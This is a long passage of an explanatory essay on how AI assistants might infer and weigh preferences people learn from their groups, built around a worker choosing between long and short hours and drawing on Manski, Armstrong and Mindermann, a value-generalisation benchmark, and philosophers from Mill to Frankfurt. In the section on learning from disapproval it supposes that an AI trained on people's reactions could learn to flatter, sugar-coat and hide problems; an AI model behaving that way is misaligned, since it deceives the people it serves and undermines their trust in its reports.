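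They could also split the group's pull of 1.6 into parts. Suppose people know that all their colleagues have chosen long hours but can make their own choice anonymously, and 71 per cent then choose long hours. The log-odds are now about 0.9. Subtracting the private leaning of 0.4 leaves a group pull of 0.5, so the other 1.1 was normative influence. The 0.5 could be informational influence, but it could also include habit or identification with colleagues. Kelman found that identification could still affect people's answers on an anonymous form.

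### What the model assumes

The most important assumption is that the two influences add up, so the group shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount, whatever their private leaning. Real people may not work like that. For example, 56 per cent of people might do whatever their colleagues do, and pick at random when their colleagues are evenly divided, while the other 44 per cent ignore their colleagues and choose long hours 73 per cent of the time. Then 88 per cent would still choose long hours when all their colleagues do, and 60 per cent when their colleagues are evenly divided. But 32 per cent would choose long hours when all their colleagues are on the other track, compared with 23 per cent in the additive model.

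The two models also describe Lena differently. In the additive model, her colleagues have moved her part of the way, as they move everyone. In the other, there is a 64 per cent chance that she copied them outright and a 36 per cent chance that they had no effect on her. Even if the designers find out which model fits the population better, the assistant still has to advise one person.

The additive model also assumes that each additional colleague on the long-hours track increases the group's influence by the same amount, but the first colleague to choose differently from the group may well matter more than the tenth. And it assumes that anonymity removes the wish for approval and changes nothing else.

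Calling $d$ a "private leaning" can mislead, because the group may have caused some of it. Suppose a year at the firm has moved Lena's $d$ from −0.5 to 0.4, so that she would now lean towards long hours whoever her colleagues were. The model gives 0.4 and doesn't show the change. It measures how much her choice depends on her colleagues now, so it counts an internalised preference as private, however she acquired it. To find out where the preference came from, the assistant would need the remarks she made before she joined.

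Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, advises researchers to start with what the data establish on their own and then add assumptions one at a time. According to his "law of decreasing credibility", stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. Suppose the assistant knew only the 88 per cent figure and assumed only that people are never put off a track because their colleagues chose it. Then $d$ could be anything up to 2, and the share who would choose long hours among evenly divided colleagues could be anything from almost nobody to 88 per cent. That range is safe but not very useful, and each assumption the assistant adds to narrow it could be wrong about Lena.

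### Groups made of their own members

So far we have assumed that people like Lena have the same private leaning at every firm. Suppose instead that people choose firms that suit them. Those with a private leaning of 2 join firms where everyone works long hours, those with a leaning of 0.4 join mixed firms, and those with a leaning of −1.2 join firms where everyone goes home at five. Observers will then find 88, 60 and 23 per cent choosing long hours, the same figures the additive model predicts, even though nobody has influenced anyone.

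Manski's *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions* (2000) gives three reasons why members of a group behave alike. In an *endogenous interaction*, a person's behaviour depends on what the others do, as when Lena works late because her colleagues do. In a *contextual interaction*, it depends on what the others are like. Lena might work late because most of her colleagues are young and live alone, and would encourage her ambitions whatever hours they worked themselves. With *correlated effects*, members behave alike because they have similar characteristics or face the same circumstances, such as a manager who promotes people who stay late. Only the endogenous interaction creates feedback. Manski's example is a school that tutors some of its pupils. If pupils do better when their schoolmates do, tutoring a few also helps the rest, whose progress then helps the tutored pupils.

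It is hard to detect an endogenous interaction from behaviour because the group's average consists of its members' choices. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, calls this the *reflection problem*. A simplified version of his model shows how it arises. Suppose that everyone in a group is alike, and that each person's weekly hours $y$ are the hours $a$ that she would work on her own account plus a fraction $\beta$ of the group's average $\bar{y}$:

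$$y = a + \beta\,\bar{y}.$$

Averaging over the group gives $\bar{y} = a + \beta\,\bar{y}$, and therefore

$$\bar{y} = \frac{a}{1-\beta}.$$

If the average is 50 hours, $a$ could be 50 with nobody influencing anybody, 25 with $\beta$ at 0.5, or 10 with $\beta$ at 0.8. All three groups have the same average, but if each person wanted to work one hour more for her own reasons, it would rise by one hour in the first group, two in the second and five in the third.

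The reflection problem gets its name from a mirror. Manski points out that someone who knew no optics could watch a person and her reflection move together indefinitely without discovering whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both.

Manski's full model allows people to differ, but the problem remains in two cases. If the characteristics that define a group also determine everything else that affects its members' behaviour, researchers can't separate the group's influence from the influence of those characteristics. If the other characteristics are unrelated to the ones that define the group, their average is the same in every group, so researchers using his linear model have nothing to compare. They can measure the group's effect only when the two sets of characteristics are moderately related.

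They also need to know which group matters. Manski imagines a researcher who has data on students' ability, ethnicity and achievement. If she assumes that students compare themselves with others of the same ability and ethnicity, the data will fit the claim that a student's achievement mirrors the group's and that ability has no direct effect. The same data will fit the claim that the group has no effect if she assumes that the group is everyone of the same ethnicity, and that ability and ethnicity can both affect achievement directly. An assistant could choose the wrong group for Lena by comparing her with her colleagues when she looks to her sister and two friends from university.

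In his paper, Manski takes no position on how common social influence is. He notes that many economists explain apparent cases by what each person wants independently of others, while sociologists tend to regard social influence as fundamental. Both views survive, he says, because it is hard to tell from data on behaviour which is right.

Lena's case is easier to interpret because her colleagues had settled on long hours before she arrived, so her choice can't have caused theirs. A common cause could still have acted on all of them. An AI can't rule out mutual influence this way if its dataset of ratings or choices doesn't record who came first.

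An AI can know that a group influenced someone's choice without knowing what the influence changed. In his later paper, Manski says that other people's actions can affect a person's constraints, expectations or preferences. Lena's colleagues may have made the shorter-hours track impractical by holding every important meeting at six, led her to expect more from long hours, or changed how much she wants to work late. If the meetings were the reason she stayed late, her preference for free evenings never changed, and the assistant would be wrong to predict that she would work late at a firm that holds its meetings in the morning.

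### A bias or something she values

Suppose the assistant's designers overcome all these difficulties and learn that $d$ is 0.4 and $c$ is 1.6. The assistant can predict how people like Lena will choose at any firm. It still can't tell whether Lena values being in step with her colleagues or whether their example leads her to choose badly by her own standards.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour can't settle this, even when an observer knows everything a person would do in every situation. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns what she wants into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. Her behaviour $\pi$ is the result of applying one to the other:

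$$p(R) = \pi.$$

An observer sees only $\pi$, and at least two pairs of planner and reward could produce Lena's behaviour. On one account, her reward from long hours is $d + c(2m-1)$, because she likes to keep the same hours as the people around her, and her planner pursues that reward fairly reliably. On the other, her reward is only $d$, and a copying habit in her planner adds $c(2m-1)$ before she acts. Both accounts give the same probability that she works long hours, for every value of $m$.

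The two accounts lead to opposite advice, however. At a firm where everyone works shorter hours, long hours are worth −1.2 to Lena on the first account, so the assistant should rank shorter hours first. On the second account they are worth 0.4, so it should rank long hours first. Both accounts predict that only 23 per cent of people like her would choose long hours there, but only the second treats the majority's choice of shorter hours as a mistake.

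Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner, which is a stronger result than this example needs. The proof takes one line, because a planner could produce the same behaviour whatever the reward was. Lena's working life also fits the theory that she hates everything she chooses and has a planner that reliably picks the option she likes least.

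The paper's main contribution is to show that an observer can't rule out that implausible theory by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward. Any pair that fits Lena's behaviour has to contain enough information to generate it. A planner that just produces that behaviour, paired with a reward of zero, contains almost nothing else, so this pair is about as short as possible. Reversing both the planner and the reward in a pair makes it only slightly longer, since this takes little more than two minus signs.

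A sensible account of Lena would probably be longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify her biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment on *anchoring*, the tendency to let an irrelevant number affect a judgement, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. An account that includes this bias also has to specify how strong it is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is informal, and they call its conclusion a conjecture. Their results about the absurd pairs also assume a reasonable programming language, one that can express a few basic operations briefly.

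More data will not help either. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post on the same result, observes that when two theories make identical predictions, their relative probability never changes. This hardly matters in physics, where a physicist can use either theory to make predictions, but it matters for an assistant, which uses its theory of Lena to advise her as well as to predict what she will do.

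People nevertheless work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must therefore share *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The Boltzmann rule is one example, though Armstrong and Mindermann think it is too strong because people's mistakes are often systematic rather than random.

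So Lena's preferences are still knowable, but part of any inference about them has to come from somewhere other than her behaviour. This is harmless for the theory that she hates everything she chooses, since everyone makes the assumption that rules it out. Conformity is harder because reasonable people disagree about whether going along with one's colleagues is a mistake. The paper cites a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviours in systematically different ways, and a study in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational. Designers who build their own view of conformity into an AI may have taken that view from the people around them.

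### Choosing the assumptions openly

Designers can at least state their assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data would be sufficient to infer people's preferences. They suggest starting with cases where people agree that someone is being irrational.

Another approach is to look for preferences in how people think as well as in what they do. People often compare two situations that differ in one respect and judge one of them better. Lena may think she would rather be home by six than by nine, or that it would be embarrassing to leave first. Designers can stipulate that these judgements are preferences and weight each one by how strongly she holds it. This stipulation doesn't follow from the data, but it is explicit, so Lena or anyone else can object to it.

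The next step is to use her second-order preferences to adjust the weights. If Lena wishes she cared less about who leaves first, the assistant reduces the weight of that concern. A faint wish of this kind would not cancel a strong preference, and she might also be glad that she cares, in which case the weight would stay as it is or rise. In terms of the model, the value to her of long hours becomes

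$$d + w\,c\,(2m-1),$$

where $w$ is the share of the group's pull that the assistant credits to her. At $w = 1$ it treats conformity as something she values, and at $w = 0$ as a bias. At the firm where everyone works shorter hours, this comes to $0.4 - 1.6w$, which is negative whenever $w$ is above a quarter. So the assistant doesn't need to know $w$ exactly. If Lena endorses more than a quarter of the pull, it should rank shorter hours first.

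This approach also lets the assistant separate the wish to belong from what the group requires. Once it has identified that Lena wants her colleagues to accept her, it can treat her late evenings as a means and look for an easier one, such as joining them for lunch. This will often be sensible, but sometimes the shared practice is part of what a person values about belonging. Someone who fasts with her religious community would not usually welcome a plan for staying in the community without fasting.

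Second-order preferences can be unreliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. Asking about a preference can even create it, though short, ordinary questions are less likely to do this than long conversations that lead a person to ideas she has never considered. Second-order preferences can also come from conformity. Lena's colleagues may have taught her to admire ambition as well as to work late, so that both her desire for long hours and her approval of that desire come from them. People disagree about whether her approval would make the preference authentic, but an assistant that uses her approval to correct for conformity should not assume that the approval is free of conformity itself.

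### Learning a correlate in place of a value

An assistant also has to generalise from the choices it has seen, and people can make the same choice for different reasons. Three people might each have several partners, with everyone's consent. The first believes on principle that adults should be free to arrange their relationships as they like. The second does it because his friends at Burning Man do. The third was born with a temperament that makes monogamy hard for him. Their lives may look much the same, and a system that recorded only their choices would give them the same value model. But a good argument might change the first man's mind and new friends might change the second's, while neither would have much effect on the third.

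An AI needs labels such as "principle" and "conformity" only if they affect what it predicts or does. Here they do, but only once circumstances change. Until then, the three explanations fit the same behaviour equally well, and the AI has to choose which one to apply in new situations.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests what language models do when the possible reasons for a person's choices are correlated. It gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain treatments, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant could conclude that she wants explanations or that she wants family doctors, and the difference matters when she needs a specialist.

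In the benchmark, a model reads a series of a user's choices between two AI agents. The user always prefers the agent with both a certain deep value and a certain shallow feature. For example, she might repeatedly choose a formal agent that avoids harm over an informal one that promotes justice. The researchers then swap the features and ask the model which agent she would choose, an informal one that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice. The *deep value generalisation rate* is the share of answers that follow the value. The values came from two established lists, one of moral duties and one of basic human values. The researchers had people check that the shallow features were shallow and that the descriptions matched their labels.

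Across nine models and more than 100,000 trials, the models followed the deeper value at an average rate of 0.30. Every model scored below 0.5, the rate expected from guessing. The rate stayed at about 0.30 whether the model saw a handful of the user's choices or forty, as one would expect if the problem was the correlation and not the amount of data. Telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the average only to 0.33, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, apparently because their reasoning focused on the shallow features. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones.

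These results show a consistent tendency in one direction, but they don't show that the models made mistakes in the ordinary sense. The user's choices fitted both explanations equally well, so an answer that followed the formal style contradicted nothing the model had seen. The benchmark counts the value as the better answer because its designers assume that values matter more to people, which is plausible but normative. Ashkinaze and colleagues also point out that a perfect correlation is a worst case, and that values don't always guide people's choices. They tested models from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3 families, which developers have since replaced, so newer models may behave differently.

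The benchmark includes conformity only as one of the deep values and didn't test whether a model can tell that a person is copying her group. But Lena's year at the firm has the same structure as the benchmark's examples. Whenever she worked late, her coworkers did too, so her record fits both a preference for long hours and a preference for keeping the same hours as everyone else. A new job could separate the two. Her calendar shows the long hours but not that they matched her coworkers', so an assistant with the tendency that Ashkinaze and colleagues found would probably learn the preference for long hours.

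### Observations that would help

Manski lists three sources of evidence about social influence: experiments that randomly assign people to groups, people's own explanations of their behavior, and records of how they behave. A personal assistant mostly has records, but some are much more informative than others.

Seeing people in several groups would help, especially groups they didn't choose. If a firm assigns new staff to teams at random, people who like long hours can't have sorted themselves into the teams that work late, although teammates will still share a manager. One person can also belong to several groups at once. Cohen-Cole (2004) argues that the reflection problem belongs to a special case, and that researchers can solve it in a more general model where people respond to more than one group. If Lena's university friends go home at five while her colleagues stay until nine, the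 assistant can at least compare how closely she follows each group.

Private choices help to separate the wish for approval from other motives. Nobody can choose a career track in secret, but Lena may sometimes work at home, where her colleagues can't see when she stops. If she stops at half past five on those days, she probably spends some of her late evenings at the office to win approval. If she works until nine at home too, she may like the work, or she may have too much of it to finish earlier.

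The most useful record would show a person changing groups. Suppose Lena, who works late, moves to a team that leaves early but has the same work and pay. If she starts leaving early within a few weeks, the group's influence was strong. If she goes on working late for months, her preference no longer depends on having colleagues who share it, even if she got it from earlier colleagues. Real moves are rarely this easy to interpret, since people often change teams because their preferences have already changed.

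The assistant can also ask Lena directly. Manski (2000) urges economists to ask people how they perceive the interactions they take part in, alongside running more controlled experiments. The assistant could ask Lena whether she would still want the long-hours job if everyone else there went home at five and nothing else about it changed. If she says no, it could ask whether she minds that her colleagues make so much difference. The first answer is evidence about $d$ and $c$, and the second is evidence about $w$, which no record of her hours could provide. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to what people say as well as to what they do, so to learn from these answers the assistant has to assume that Lena is mostly sincere and knows herself fairly well. That is a much weaker assumption than a complete theory of which of her choices are mistakes, and the assistant can partly test it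 by asking again in different words a month later.

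## Reasons to count preferences learned from a group

Suppose Lena tells an AI assistant that if she moved to a firm where everyone went home at five, she would want to go home at five too. Her colleagues evidently strongly influence what she wants, and some designers would have the assistant discount her preference for that reason. There are four main arguments against discounting it, but they don't all support counting it unchanged.

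### Every preference has a social history

The broadest argument doesn't depend on any details about Lena.

1. If social influence is a reason to discount a preference, it is a reason to discount every preference with social causes.
2. All of a person's preferences have social causes.
3. An AI can't reasonably discount all of a person's preferences, because it would have nothing left to go on.
4. So social influence is not a reason to discount a preference.

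The preferences that matter when Lena chooses a job plausibly all have social causes, though some of her other preferences don't. Nobody had to teach her to dislike being cold, for example. But perhaps she arrived at the firm wanting shorter hours because her parents were always home for dinner and disapproved of neighbours who weren't. If the assistant ignores the preferences she learned from her colleagues and uses her earlier ones, it favours her parents' influence over her colleagues'. There may be a good reason to do that, but it can't be that her colleagues' influence was social, because her parents' influence was social too.

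Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish two ways other people influence a preference. The influence can be instrumental, as when someone follows a norm because it is convenient. It can also be constitutive, as in their examples of a parent's concern for a child's well-being and a feminist's desire to uphold a norm of equality. It is hard to say what either person would want if nobody else had influenced them.

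In *Social drives 2*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) suggests why social influence might reach so far. He thinks of the brain as a reinforcement learning system with a built-in reward function that includes dozens of drives, so that pain is bad and eating when hungry is good, for example. One drive, which he calls *Approval Reward*, makes a person feel good when her friends or people she admires seem to like her or what she is doing, and bad when they seem not to. Imagining their reaction has a similar but weaker effect, and Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if a typical person imagined such reactions 10,000 times a day.

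Byrnes imagines having an urge to read in bed and another to go for a walk alone. If his friends admire people who love the outdoors and find reading embarrassing, he will probably come to see walking as what he really wants and reading as an addiction. If they admire well-read people, he will see reading as his real desire and blame the walks on restlessness. Their approval also affects which urge he wants to have. If Byrnes is right, such second-order preferences are among the most social that people have. He thinks even rebels usually follow norms, which they may get from film characters, historical figures or a circle that admires being unique.

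This account is still a hypothesis. Byrnes's earlier post *Valence & Liking / Admiring* proposed a separate innate drive to feel liked and admired, but he now thinks this wish is one of several effects of Approval Reward. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he sketches how the brain might produce such drives and says he becomes less confident as the article goes on. The account is also slightly at odds with Mauter and Liljeholm's finding that gamblers copied one another without any sign of enjoying agreement. But the gamblers were agreeing with strangers, and Byrnes expects the reward to be strongest with friends and people one admires.

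A more serious objection to the argument is that social influences differ in kind. A colleague might change Lena's mind by showing her interesting work, setting a good example, lying about promotion rates or threatening to make her life miserable. Someone can discount preferences produced by lies and threats without discounting those produced by a good example.

Defenders of the argument can accept this and still ask the designers which social causes disqualify a preference, and why. It isn't enough to say that Lena got hers from her colleagues, and a better answer is hard to give because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report no obvious way to separate legitimate from illegitimate changes in a person's values. Byrnes also points out that people are selective about whose norms they adopt. Thirteen-year-olds, for example, copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. If Lena picked up a taste for long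 hours from her colleagues and not from her equally hard-working landlord, that may reveal something about whom she admires. The argument rules out discounting every preference that has social causes, but it doesn't show that the assistant should count Lena's preference for long hours.

### What her colleagues may know

The next argument gives a positive reason to count Lena's preference, which is that her colleagues may have known something she didn't.

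1. When Lena arrived, her colleagues had tried the long-hours track and she had not.
2. People who have tried an option usually know more about it, and their choices reflect what they know.
3. So Lena's preference is better informed because she took their choices into account.
4. An AI should give more weight to better-informed preferences.
5. So it should give weight to this one.

People reason this way all the time, often rightly. A visitor to a strange town who picks the busy restaurant over the empty one will probably eat better. But if she learns that the customers all came on one coach, whose driver always stops there, she no longer has a reason to prefer the busy restaurant. A friend who insisted on it because she had wanted it a minute ago would not be helping her. The argument supports using Lena's preference as evidence of what is good, but not counting it at face value.

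Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a similar approach, in which an AI tries to satisfy the preferences a person would have if she were better informed. They consider it a partial solution, because preferences also change without people becoming better informed.

Someone who wants the assistant to count Lena's preference as it stands could reply that the assistant will rarely find out what her colleagues knew. Much of what people learn about a job is hard to put into words, and little of it appears in her calendar. When the assistant has no other information about the long-hours track, her preference may be the best summary of the available evidence, and both treatments will favour that track. They diverge once the assistant learns something she and her colleagues didn't know.

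How much Lena could learn from her colleagues also depends on how they made their own choices. If forty of them compared both tracks carefully, she had forty judgements to learn from, but if three did and the rest copied them, she had only about three. She couldn't have told these cases apart from what she saw in the office. Byrnes thinks tastes can spread through a group with very little evidence behind them. He says that if people enjoy something partly because others do, they may end up caring deeply about almost anything.

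Copying does less damage if people go on to judge for themselves, as visitors to the online music market seem to have done. Even if Lena's colleagues joined the long-hours track only because others had, they may have stayed for years when they could easily have switched, and that would be new evidence of what they prefer. So the assistant could learn more from how many people have switched tracks, and in which direction, than from how many are on each. People who have switched have also tried both tracks, so they can compare them better than someone who has only ever worked long hours.

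### Preferences that depend on what others do

Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), argues that a person prefers to follow a social norm provided that enough other people follow it and enough of them expect her to follow it too, perhaps with some penalty if she doesn't. For example, someone who queues in London but pushes forward in a city where nobody queues may have the same conditional preference in both places. David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), analyses a simpler case, in which people just want to coordinate. Most drivers don't care which side of the road they drive on, as long as everyone else uses the same side.

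These examples suggest a third argument.

1. Many people's preferences have the form "I want to do this if enough other people do it".
2. If an AI leaves out the condition, it attributes to the person a preference she doesn't have.
3. A value model should represent the preferences that a person has.
4. So it should include the condition.

The table gives invented scores out of ten for how satisfied Lena would be with her working life in four situations.

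| | Colleagues work long hours | Colleagues work shorter hours |
|---|---|---|
| Lena works long hours | 7 | 2 |
| Lena works shorter hours | 3 | 9 |

At her old firm, she worked long hours because her colleagues did. Staying late with them scored 7 for her, while leaving earlier scored 3. An assistant that concluded only that she prefers long hours would have her work late alone at a firm where everyone else goes home at five. She would score 2 there, when leaving with the others would have scored 9.

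If the designers average each row to remove her colleagues' influence, long hours score 4.5 and shorter hours score 6, so the assistant recommends shorter hours everywhere. At a firm where everyone works late, following that advice would give her a score of 3 instead of 7. The full table avoids both mistakes. It also lets the assistant compare her two offers. If the staff at each firm work the hours that the job requires, the long-hours job scores 7 and the shorter-hours job scores 9, so the assistant ranks the shorter-hours job first unless the difference in pay outweighs this.

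Lena could have changed her mind without any change in the scores. She may have arrived expecting her colleagues to leave early and then found that they didn't. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that her choices alone can't confirm the table, so the assistant would have to ask her.

Some models already take other people into account. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe recursive utility functions, in which one person's utility depends partly on other people's, and models in which rewards depend on social norms. They think these models are useful but give an AI little help in judging whether a norm is influencing someone appropriately.

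That objection also applies to the argument, because an accurate description of a preference is not by itself a reason to promote it. A man being robbed prefers to hand over his wallet if the robber has a gun. An AI should record the condition, but it would be strange to conclude that he values giving away his wallet. Lena's condition could be similar. Perhaps leaving early at the old firm scores only 3 because her colleagues would sneer at her.

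But many of these conditions involve no threat. Drivers are glad to have a rule about which side to use, and Lena may want to keep her colleagues' hours because her work goes better when they are around. Bicchieri's two conditions suggest how to tell the difference. The assistant could ask Lena whether she would still work late if all her colleagues did but none of them cared whether she did. If she would, she may be coordinating with them or treating their choices as evidence. If she wouldn't, their expectations matter to her, and the assistant could ask whether she thinks those expectations are fair. People often think such expectations are fair, as with queueing. Even in the robbery, an adviser has to take the gun into account, because ignoring it could get the man killed.

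### Belonging as an interest

Another reason for the assistant to take Lena's colleagues into account is that fitting in with them may be good for her, whatever she thinks of long hours.

1. It is good for a person to belong to a group that accepts her.
2. Acting against a group's practices can cost her that acceptance.
3. An assistant should count what is good for the person it serves.
4. So it should give some weight to fitting in with the group.

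In *The Relentless Pursuit of Acceptance and Belonging*, Leary and Gabriel (2022) find that people pursue acceptance in much of what they do, including attending to their appearance, trying to achieve things, and conforming. They say that concerns about acceptance typically come with lowered self-esteem and emotions such as social anxiety, embarrassment, hurt feelings and guilt. This is some evidence that losing acceptance harms people. It doesn't settle whether belonging is good in itself or only for what it brings, but Lena's assistant can give belonging weight either way.

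If Lena had been the only person to leave at five, she could have lost out even if nobody was trying to punish her. She would have missed the conversations at seven about which projects were worth joining, and her colleagues might gradually have stopped thinking of her when they needed help.

But she would have faced those drawbacks at her old firm. Now that she is leaving, her former colleagues' approval matters much less, unless they remain friends. The argument is therefore a reason to choose whichever new job gives her a group she can belong to. Byrnes notes that people sometimes lose touch with friends who disapprove of their interests and make new friends who approve. An assistant that assumed her group was fixed would miss this possibility.

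An AI that followed this argument would also seem to reward groups for treating dissenters badly. Suppose that colleagues at one firm tease people who leave early, while colleagues at another refuse to speak to them. People who leave early lose more at the second firm, so an AI that counts belonging will give more weight to staying late there. It will therefore do more to enforce the harsher group's norm.

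For a personal assistant, this may be acceptable. It can warn Lena about the penalties without approving of them, and if it ignored them, she would have to find out about them herself. But an AI that sets working hours for a whole firm has some control over the penalties. If it treats them as fixed, it helps keep them in place. The same is true of a language model that gives career advice to millions of people. So the case for counting the penalties for not belonging is strongest when an AI advises one person who can't change the group.

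### Standards for a role

Some researchers think AI systems should aim directly at shared standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do this, although the developers describe it as learning people's preferences. A rater who marks an answer as harmful is usually applying a standard of harmfulness rather than reporting what she would like to read, so her rating is evidence about that standard.

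Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose AI should aim to meet the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume that a preference from one context carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is best. It lets her values change without manipulating her, and it respects other people's preferences and values.

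An assistant that met this standard might not give Lena a definite ranking. It could tell her that she came to like long hours among particular colleagues and help her find out what the new ones are like. That seems like good advice, but the assistant would still have to decide how much to say about her colleagues' influence, and a poor choice could push her one way or the other.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in an AI system to negotiate its standards. In their example, most users say they would enjoy a language model that could generate copyrighted short stories. A system that added up preferences would produce the stories, whereas a negotiated standard might give copyright holders a veto. They expect people to agree on rules more easily than on a way of comparing everyone's preferences. An AI would also have less to learn, since it would only need to comply with a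 limited set of rules.

People may fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers could then use the rules people would hypothetically agree to, or that each party could run its own system if that system hardly affected anyone else. They acknowledge that disagreement is more dangerous when a system seriously harms outsiders.

Groups still influence what people agree to in a negotiation, because the negotiators have conformed too. If nearly everyone worked long hours, they might agree that a good assistant should encourage ambition. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want each party to receive a justification that it could not reasonably reject, and "everyone here does it" would not persuade many outsiders. Hypothetical agreement offers less protection against group influence, because someone has to guess what the outsiders would have said.

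### Appropriate behaviour without agreement

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo and colleagues (2025) don't expect people's values to converge and don't think a stable society depends on it. They borrow two terms from the blogger Scott Alexander. According to *mistake theory*, people disagree because they are misinformed or reason badly, so a sufficiently intelligent AI might find the right answers. According to *conflict theory*, in the paper's sense, people often disagree because their interests, values and ways of life really differ. Leibo and colleagues favour conflict theory and compare society to a patchwork quilt, with conventions, norms and institutions as the stitches. For example, legislators from opposing parties can pass laws together without sharing values because they follow the same rules of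 procedure.

Leibo and colleagues want AI systems to behave appropriately, by following the explicit and unspoken norms of the setting they are in. A mildly offensive joke might be fine from an assistant for comedy writers but unacceptable from one that gives technical support. Often an AI can't determine what would be appropriate, because it has only the text of a prompt, which doesn't show whether the user is in a quiet library or a casino. Its designers then have to choose defaults bland enough to be acceptable in the strictest setting.

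On this view, group norms count regardless of what any individual prefers. If Lena's old firm used an AI to organise meetings, the AI should learn when people there expect to meet, even if some of them would rather go home.

One worry is that counting these preferences amounts to relativism, so that any norm is as good as any other wherever people follow it. Leibo and colleagues reply that appropriateness isn't purely subjective. They also argue that supposedly neutral principles carry assumptions from their designers' moral traditions, and that trying to implement a single vision of human values risks coercion. That warning is reasonable, but local norms can be coercive too, and the people who suffer most under them may have had little say in them.

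The view is also of limited help to Lena. She is trying to decide which firm to join, and norms of appropriateness cover how to behave at either firm once she is there.

### Learning from disapproval

A 2023 proposal in machine ethics is that AI systems could learn norms somewhat as children do, by noticing when people disapprove. The reasoning is that nobody can write down a complete list of human values, and that people often make moral judgements intuitively and find reasons for them afterwards. An AI would therefore respond to social signals, including non-verbal ones. In a simple version, it would use people's reactions to estimate the difference between what it did and what they wanted, and learn to reduce that difference. The proposal applies to systems that act among people, such as robots and voice assistants, not to those that only process data.

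If Lena's old firm trained a scheduling system this way, people might sigh when it double-booked someone and raise their eyebrows when it marked someone as unavailable after five. The system would soon learn to avoid both, although nobody had written down either rule. But it would not learn that double booking wastes everyone's time, while the rule about staying after five may benefit nobody. The proposal includes a warning that conformity is generally useful but can also keep bad practices going. A system guided only by disapproval would have no other standard for judging those practices.

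A system that learns to avoid disapproval may also learn to hide things. Byrnes thinks that the wish for approval leads people to be helpful, but also to flatter, sugar-coat and pretend not to notice problems. An AI trained on people's reactions could learn similar habits if those habits led to fewer complaints.

The AI would also have to work out what each reaction meant. A reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that people sometimes punish harmless violations of norms, such as wearing unfashionable clothes. Byrnes suggested that people first get angry with those who make their lives worse, and everyone learns to see anger as a sign of what the angry person cares about. People then also get angry to show their friends what they stand for. If he is right, disapproval sometimes means that the AI has harmed someone and sometimes only that a person wants to impress an audience. Designers could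 reduce the confusion by giving more weight to reactions expressed in private and to those of people affected by the AI's actions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly suggest that developers collecting ratings of harmfulness might choose raters from the groups most at risk, partly because they tend to know more about the harm.

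## Testing whether a preference is a person's own

John Stuart Mill complained in chapter 3 of *On Liberty* (1859) that people asked what others of their rank and income usually did, instead of what would suit their own character. He thought it no longer occurred to them to want anything that wasn't customary, so they weren't giving up what they wanted in order to fit in. They "like in crowds", he wrote, and had ignored their own nature for so long that they had lost it.

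Mill's conformists are harder for an AI to deal with than people who merely comply, because an assistant that disregarded their conformity would find no separate private preference to serve instead.

Mill thought it absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything before us, and he accepted that customs are some evidence of what has worked. But he gave three reasons for not simply adopting them. Other people's experience may be narrow, or they may have misread it. They may have read it correctly, but what suits them may not suit someone else. And even if a custom is good and suits her, a person who follows it only because it is the custom gets no practice in judging for herself. The last reason would apply to Lena even if the long-hours job were the better one.

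For Mill, a person's desires are her own when they express her nature as she has developed it, but he didn't explain how anyone could tell. Later philosophers have proposed tests. Some ask whether she approves of the preference, some how she came to have it, and some what she would want after ideal reflection. (Other theories look at what the preference is for, or at the person's position in society.)

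### Whether she approves of it

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt compares two drug addicts who both want the drug and take it. One hates his addiction and wants the desire to stop controlling what he does, while the other is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the desire if it faded. Frankfurt thinks the desire is the willing addict's own in a way that it isn't the unwilling addict's, because the willing addict wants to act on it.

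To apply the test to Lena, the assistant would find out whether she wants her liking for long hours to decide which job she takes. The preference is hers if she is glad to have become ambitious, but it is more like a craving if she wishes she could still leave at five without feeling lazy. If she has never considered the matter, the test can't settle whether the preference is hers. This is probably the usual situation, since few people have a view about whether they should have everyday tastes, such as a liking for espresso.

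The assistant would need to know what Lena thinks of her own preferences, and a calendar contains almost nothing about that. Her messages might help. A message like "I hate that I check my email at dinner now" is evidence that she disapproves of the habit, although people also complain about habits they would defend if anyone else criticised them. So the assistant would usually have to ask her, and could then use her answers to adjust the weight it gives her preferences, as in the approach to inference described earlier.

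The best-known difficulty is a regress. If Lena's approval makes the preference hers, something has to make the approval hers. A further approval could do that, but it would need the same support. Frankfurt first answered that a person can identify with a desire so decisively that questions about higher levels no longer arise. In a later essay, "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), he compared this to checking a sum. Someone who has added up the figures and is confident of the result could always check again, but it isn't arbitrary for her to stop.

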